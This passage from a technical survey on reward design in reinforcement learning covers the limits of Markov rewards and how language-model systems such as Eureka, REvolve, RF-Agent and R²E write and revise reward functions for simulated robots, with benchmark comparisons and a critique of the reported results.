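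One way around the limit is to use several Markov rewards. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that together they can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the alternating example, one reward could count uses of action 1 and another uses of action 2, and each would have to average at least one half. Only the two acceptable policies meet both conditions. Uchibe and Doya's robots already used thresholds of this kind for collisions, battery packs and mating.

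Another option is a reward machine, which tracks relevant past events and changes the reward accordingly. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a ranking of four policies that reward machines can produce and Markov rewards cannot. Linear temporal logic, a language for stating conditions on a whole history, can also produce this ranking. But in a deterministic environment, a formula in this logic only divides deterministic policies into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it cannot rank three such policies from best to worst, as a Markov reward can.

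The theorem is less of an obstacle for a search that only has to produce one good agent. In the alternating example, a reward of 1 for using action 1 on the left and action 2 on the right makes one of the acceptable policies the only best one. The theorem rules out a reward that leaves the choice between the acceptable policies open. The lack of such a reward could matter when a single reward has to work in many environments and a different acceptable policy is practical in each.

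Abel and colleagues asked only whether a reward can express a task, and left how well an agent learns from it for later. Sorg's bird shows that access to the past can matter just as much for learning. Its reward was a weighted sum of only two terms, one of the most restrictive structures in any of these searches. But one term depended on how long ago the bird had last taken the same action in the same state, which the current state doesn't reveal. A table with a separate number for every state and action could not have reproduced this reward.

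## Language models as the source of new candidates

Genetic programming can give a reward almost any form, but its mutations are random, and many of them make a program worse or change nothing. A language model can write the changes instead, while the rest of the search stays the same. Given a description of the task and the code of the environment, the model writes a reward function as a program. After an agent has trained with this reward, the model receives statistics from the training run and writes a revised version.

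### One iteration of Eureka

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, used GPT-4 in this way to write rewards for simulated robots. One iteration of their system, Eureka, has five steps:

1. Eureka gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the environment's code that calculates the agent's observations. This code contains the variables that a reward can use.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions independently of one another. Each is a Python program that returns the total reward and the value of each term.
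3. Eureka trains one agent with each program that runs and scores the agent with the designer's fitness measure.
4. It selects the reward with the highest fitness and lists the fitness and the value of every reward term at about ten points during training.
5. It sends this reward and its statistics back to GPT-4 and asks for 16 improved versions.

The request includes general advice for GPT-4, such as to consider rescaling, rewriting or dropping a term that hardly changes during training. Writing 16 programs at once also protects the search against programming errors. Even if each program had a 70% chance of failing to run, the chance that all 16 would fail is about 0.3%.

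In one of the published examples, a robot hand has to turn an object to a target orientation, and the fitness measure counts successes in a row. GPT-4's first reward was exp(−20d), where d is 0 when the object matches the target and grows with the mismatch. The best fitness during training was 9.29. GPT-4 then added a penalty:

reward = exp(−20d) − p, where p = exp(−10(ω − 5)) if ω > 5, and 0 otherwise

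Here ω is the speed at which the object turns. GPT-4 described p as a penalty for large speeds, but the penalty shrinks as the speed rises above 5. It is close to 1 just above 5, 0.37 at 5.1, and below 0.0001 at 6. Fitness still rose to 10.43. The penalty may have helped by discouraging the agent from speeding up a slow turn past 5, or the rise may just have been luck, since each candidate gets only one training run.

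The statistics were more useful in a task where a humanoid has to run. The reward was exp(v) + exp(h), with v the forward speed and h the height of the torso. The speed term had reached 235, while the height term had stayed between 3.0 and 3.3. GPT-4 changed the terms to exp(v/5) and exp(h/10) and subtracted a penalty for effort. At the speed that had produced 235, the new speed term is about 3. The best fitness rose from 3.79 to 4.37. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm would have received only the fitness of 3.79, which doesn't show that one term was much larger than the other.

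### Eureka against human-written rewards

A single search tests 16 candidates in each of five iterations. Ma and colleagues ran five separate searches per task, for a total of 16 × 5 × 5 = 400 training runs, and kept the best reward. They then trained five new agents with that reward, so the final scores don't depend on one lucky run.

Eureka was tested on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of copies of an environment on a graphics processor, and on 20 tasks for a pair of robot hands. The researchers who designed the tasks wrote the rewards used for comparison. Eureka matched or beat these rewards on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks, which is 24 of 29, or 83%. The paper's abstract describes this as the share of tasks on which Eureka outperforms human experts, but it includes ties.

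Eureka's average improvement over the human rewards was 52%, on a scale where 1 is the score with the human reward and 0 is the score of an agent that receives the fitness measure as its reward. Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so that a few outliers would not dominate the average. The human rewards had an advantage because the PPO settings suited them, while Eureka benefited from selecting its rewards with the same fitness measure that decided the comparison.

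Ma and colleagues write that earlier evolutionary methods "search over only parameters within provided reward templates". This is true of AutoRL, but Niekum and colleagues, whom they also cite, used genetic programming to evolve the reward formula as well. Eureka differs more clearly from earlier methods in that it produced working rewards for much harder tasks and used the same general instructions for all of them.

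One of Eureka's baselines, L2R, does use a template. A language model chooses from reward terms that people wrote beforehand, and L2R adds the chosen terms together. Although many of these terms came from the human-written rewards, L2R did worse than Eureka's first iteration when both had tested the same number of candidates. This comparison probably overstates how much a template hurts performance, because L2R gave every term the same weight. A search over the weights of the same terms would have been a stronger baseline.

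### Populations, trees and roles

Eureka revises only the best reward from the latest iteration. The next 16 candidates build on that reward even if an earlier one was better, although Eureka keeps the earlier reward and can return it at the end. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this search is greedy rather than evolutionary, because it has no lasting population and no crossover.

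The REvolve system keeps candidates in 13 sub-populations and adds up to 16 new ones per generation. For each new candidate, it picks a sub-population and then one or two parents, favoring those with higher fitness. With equal probability, GPT-4 then either changes one term of a parent's reward (mutation) or combines the best terms of two parents (crossover). REvolve keeps the child if its fitness is at least the average of its sub-population, and occasionally moves candidates between sub-populations.

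Crossover by a language model can avoid some of the problems of random crossover. When two parent programs contain the same speed term, GPT-4 can include it only once. It can also rescale a term from one parent to suit the other.

REvolve gets its fitness scores from people. In each generation, ten volunteers each watch 20 pairs of short videos and choose the better behaviour in each pair. REvolve converts these choices into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a win against a highly rated opponent counts for more. The volunteers also note what they liked and disliked, and GPT-4 receives these comments when it revises the reward.

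Hazra and colleagues chose this approach for tasks such as driving, where good behaviour is hard to define. They argue that anyone who could write a good fitness measure could write a good reward just as easily. This argument is convincing for driving style, but it does not hold for every task. Distance travelled was a good enough fitness measure for AutoRL's humanoid, but it gives no guidance on how to learn to walk.

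In the final comparison, a new group of people rated REvolve's agents above Eureka's in driving (1575 to 1499), humanoid running (1586 to 1557) and opening a door with a robot hand (1594 to 1522). Both systems had used human feedback. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer REvolve's agent in about 61%, 54% and 60% of comparisons. Hazra and colleagues ran each search with only two random seeds, so the differences, especially the smallest, could be due to chance.

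Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, arrange the candidates in a tree, where each revision is a child of the reward it came from. To decide which reward to revise next, RF-Agent starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

value + λ × [ √(2 ln(N + 1) / n) + self-assessment ]

The value reflects the best fitness found so far in that branch, on a scale from 0 to 1. N is the number of visits to the parent and n is the number of visits to the child, so the square root is large for branches the search has rarely tried. The self-assessment is the language model's estimate of how likely the reward is to produce an expert agent.

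Suppose one branch has a value of 0.8 after six visits and another has 0.5 after one visit. Without the self-assessment, their totals at λ = 0.5 are 1.22 and 1.52, so the search tries the less-visited branch. At λ = 0.1, the totals are 0.88 and 0.70, so it returns to the higher-valued one. RF-Agent lowers λ as the search goes on. It makes the same trade-off between prediction and uncertainty as AutoRL's bandit, but over a tree of programs instead of a range of weights.

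RF-Agent prompts the language model for five kinds of revision: changing the reward's structure, changing its weights, reusing terms from one of the best rewards elsewhere in the search tree, learning from the sequence of revisions that led to the current reward, and writing a deliberately different reward.

R²E (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best rewards from the whole search in an elite pool and gives the language model three roles. The Explorer sees two rewards from the pool and writes one with a different structure. The Guardian makes cautious changes to the best reward, and the Evolver combines two rewards. After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates, then 8, then 4 and finally none, and the other two roles split the rest equally. In a task where a robot hand turns an object, the Explorer's candidates scored 4.9 on average, against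 18.8 for the Guardian's and 17.7 for the Evolver's. Exploring therefore uses many training runs on poor rewards, which is a reason to do it early.

### Four methods with the same language model

Chang and colleagues compared the four methods on six Isaac Gym tasks. Each method used the language model Qwen3-Max and tested 80 candidates, and REvolve ran without human feedback. Higher is better for every measure in the table. The last two rows are scaled so that the human reward scores 1.

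| Task and measure | Human | Eureka | REvolve | RF-Agent | R²E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 6.33 | 6.59 | 4.43 | 6.72 | 7.26 |
| Anymal, minus the error in following commands | −0.023 | −0.025 | −0.017 | −0.015 | −0.014 |
| Quadcopter, minus the distance to the target | −0.091 | −0.042 | −0.039 | −0.027 | −0.021 |
| AllegroHand, successes in a row | 11.37 | 19.24 | 21.96 | 20.42 | 23.45 |
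| FrankaCabinet, success in opening a drawer | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| ShadowHand, successes in a row | 6.94 | 4.93 | 8.16 | 7.97 | 8.96 |
| Average of all six (arithmetic) | 1.00 | 1.46 | 1.97 | 2.15 | 2.49 |
| Average without FrankaCabinet (arithmetic) | 1.00 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 1.26 | 1.36 |

R²E did best on every task. Eureka fell below the human reward on ShadowHand and, very slightly, on Anymal, although Ma and colleagues had reported that it at least matched the human reward on both. This comparison used a different language model, and Eureka apparently had one search of 80 candidates instead of the best of five searches. Chance may also have played a part, since the gap on ShadowHand is only about 1.7 standard errors if each score is an average of five training runs.

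The average over all six tasks depends heavily on the drawer task. The human reward hardly works on that task, so a method that succeeds every time scores more than 8 on the human scale. Without the drawer task, R²E's lead over Eureka shrinks from 1.03 to 0.23. Chang and colleagues report an average of 1.85 for REvolve, but their own scores for the six tasks give a higher average.

Chang and colleagues ran all the baselines themselves. They also tested different settings of R²E on some of the tasks in the comparison, so their method may have had more tuning than its rivals. When they gave each role a fixed share of the candidates instead of shifting from exploration to refinement, R²E scored 6.58 on Ant, 20.72 on AllegroHand and 0.82 on FrankaCabinet, almost the same as RF-Agent.

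Luck in the search adds further uncertainty. With a pool of 16 rewards instead of five, R²E's score on Ant fell to 3.84, below the 4.83 from a search that stopped after its first round. A pool always keeps its best reward, so later rounds should not make the result worse. Either the 16-reward search had an unlucky first round, or its winning reward scored well in one training run and failed when new agents trained with it.

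### Prior knowledge or selection

A language model has learned from a great deal of code and text about robots, so it might write good rewards without an evolutionary search. Ma and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4 write 32 rewards without revising any. The best of them did worse than Eureka did after two iterations, when it had also tested 32 candidates. This supports revising rewards, but it doesn't show how 80 unrevised rewards would compare with Eureka's full five iterations, which test 80 candidates.

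Chang and colleagues' experiments with different budgets also support using more rounds. In the Pen task, two hands pull the cap off a pen, and scores are success rates.

| Rounds × candidates per round | Total candidates | Ant | AllegroHand | Pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.58 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.07 | 0.60 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.63 | 0.65 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.93 | 0.75 |
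| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.45 | 0.90 |

Five rounds of eight candidates beat three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, with fewer candidates in total. But the model contributes a lot before any parents are selected. On AllegroHand, the best of 16 first attempts (first row) already beat the human reward by a wide margin. These results agree only partly with *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, in which writing all the candidates at once worked about as well as revising them on seven of ten tasks.

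These tests don't isolate the effect of selection, because the prompt for a revision, unlike the prompt for a first attempt, includes both a reward that did well and statistics from training. The statistics clearly matter, since Eureka's average on the Isaac Gym tasks fell by 28.6% when Ma and colleagues sent GPT-4 only the fitness scores. A test of selection would keep the statistics but give the model a randomly chosen earlier reward instead of the best one.

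Chang and colleagues describe a search for a reward for lifting a pot with two hands. The first round achieved nothing, and all its rewards were equally bad, so selecting among them could not guide the search and random mutation would have had to continue blindly. The Explorer instead wrote a reward with new terms for moving the pot upwards and for gripping both handles evenly, and this one worked. Its success probably came from the language model's knowledge of how people lift things or from its analysis of the failed attempts.

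Gao and colleagues repeated their comparison with a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, and a larger one, GPT-4o. This makes it possible to compare the effect of a better model with that of a better search. On their published averages over seven tasks, Eureka rose from 0.63 with the small model to 2.00 with the larger one, but most of that rise comes from the drawer task. The averages over the other six tasks are:

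| Method | GPT-4o-mini (arithmetic) | GPT-4o (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.83 | 1.19 |
| REvolve, without human feedback | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| RF-Agent | 1.25 | 1.34 |

Switching from Eureka to RF-Agent raised the average by 0.42 with the small model but only 0.15 with the larger one. Switching to the larger model raised Eureka's average by 0.36. A better search can therefore partly make up for a weaker model, but it seems to matter less as models improve. Both models are much weaker than current ones, so the benefit of an elaborate search may now be even smaller.

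The evidence for populations and crossover is mixed. REvolve has no clear advantage over Eureka here, but in the experiments by Hazra and colleagues, the version of REvolve without human feedback beat the corresponding version of Eureka on all three tasks. They also found that in the driving task, crossover alone worked better than mutation alone, and using both worked best.

None of the four papers included genetic programming or random mutation as a baseline in its main comparisons. These comparisons therefore show how different ways of using a language model compare with each other, but not how much better the model's revisions are than random ones.

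### What people still have to supply

A language model doesn't need a template with fixed terms, and it can combine terms in ways that a weighted sum cannot. R²E's final reward for lifting the pot contains this term:

near × lifted × exp(−4 × speed)

The first two factors are 1 if the pot is close to its target and high enough, and 0 otherwise. The robot therefore gets a bonus for holding the pot still only when the pot meets both conditions, as with the cup and the table. One of Eureka's rewards for ShadowHand also multiplies two terms. It scored 1.45 on the human scale, even though its values had a correlation of −0.26 with those of the human reward. This correlation shows that GPT-4 had not simply copied the human reward.

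The instructions given to the language model still impose some structure on the rewards. Hazra and colleagues ask GPT-4 for a sum of terms but leave the number of terms and their formulas open. Eureka's instructions suggest exponential functions, which may explain why so many of its rewards contain them, including the faulty speed penalty.

People also decide which variables a reward can use, and Eureka's instructions forbid any others. Defining these variables can take a good deal of design work. For example, the code GPT-4 receives for the humanoid already calculates how upright the body is, where it is heading and how far it is from its target.

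A designer can also supply a first reward for the language model to improve. In one of Ma and colleagues' tasks, two robot hands have to pour water from a kettle into a bucket. The human-written reward subtracts the distance between each hand and its handle. Once both hands are close, it adds 0.5 − 2d, where d is the distance from the kettle's spout to the bucket's handle. This term is negative when d is above 0.25, so it penalizes the robot for taking hold of both handles unless the spout is already near the bucket. During training, the left hand mostly stayed just outside the range where the term applies.

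GPT-4 replaced the term with 1 − 2d, which stays positive up to a distance of 0.5. It also multiplied the new term by 5 and reduced the effect of the hand distances. The success rate rose from 11% to 91%. A search over the weights could have made the old penalty smaller, but it could not have turned the penalty into a bonus at distances between 0.25 and 0.5 without also rewarding the robot for keeping the spout away from the bucket. This example fits Ma and colleagues' suggestion that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them.

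People still have to supply the fitness measure, and it can miss what they want. In another experiment, Ma and colleagues replaced the training statistics with a person's remarks about a running humanoid. The first agent moved in squat jumps, the second walked like a duck, and the third hopped on one foot. In one revision, GPT-4 dropped a penalty for a low torso that it had added earlier, and the person had to ask for it back. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the final agent to Eureka's original one, although the final agent ran a little more slowly.

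### Training runs remain the main cost

All four methods score a candidate by training an agent with it. They usually test far fewer candidates than AutoRL or the CartPole search, but on harder tasks, and the total can still be large. Gao and colleagues allowed 512 candidates per task for the two-handed robots. Even with that many, Eureka and REvolve, using GPT-4o-mini, had less than half the success rate of the human rewards on tasks such as stacking blocks.

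REvolve took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors to train the 16 agents of one generation in the driving task, and 24 hours in each of the other two tasks. Seven generations therefore take about 5,600 processor hours for driving and 2,700 for each of the others. R²E needs far less time because its simulator, Isaac Gym, runs thousands of simulations at once. A whole search on four graphics processors took 48 minutes for Ant and about 12 hours for AllegroHand.

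The language model adds little to the time or expense of a search. Chang and colleagues report that it takes one to three minutes per round and costs less than one yuan per search. Greatly reducing the computation therefore requires training fewer agents or training them for less time, as EvoNav does with its proxy evaluations. DERL, which also trains the model that proposes the rewards, still trains a separate agent for every formula. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that RF-Agent finds better rewards but does not reduce the need for repeated training, which they name as the next problem to work on.
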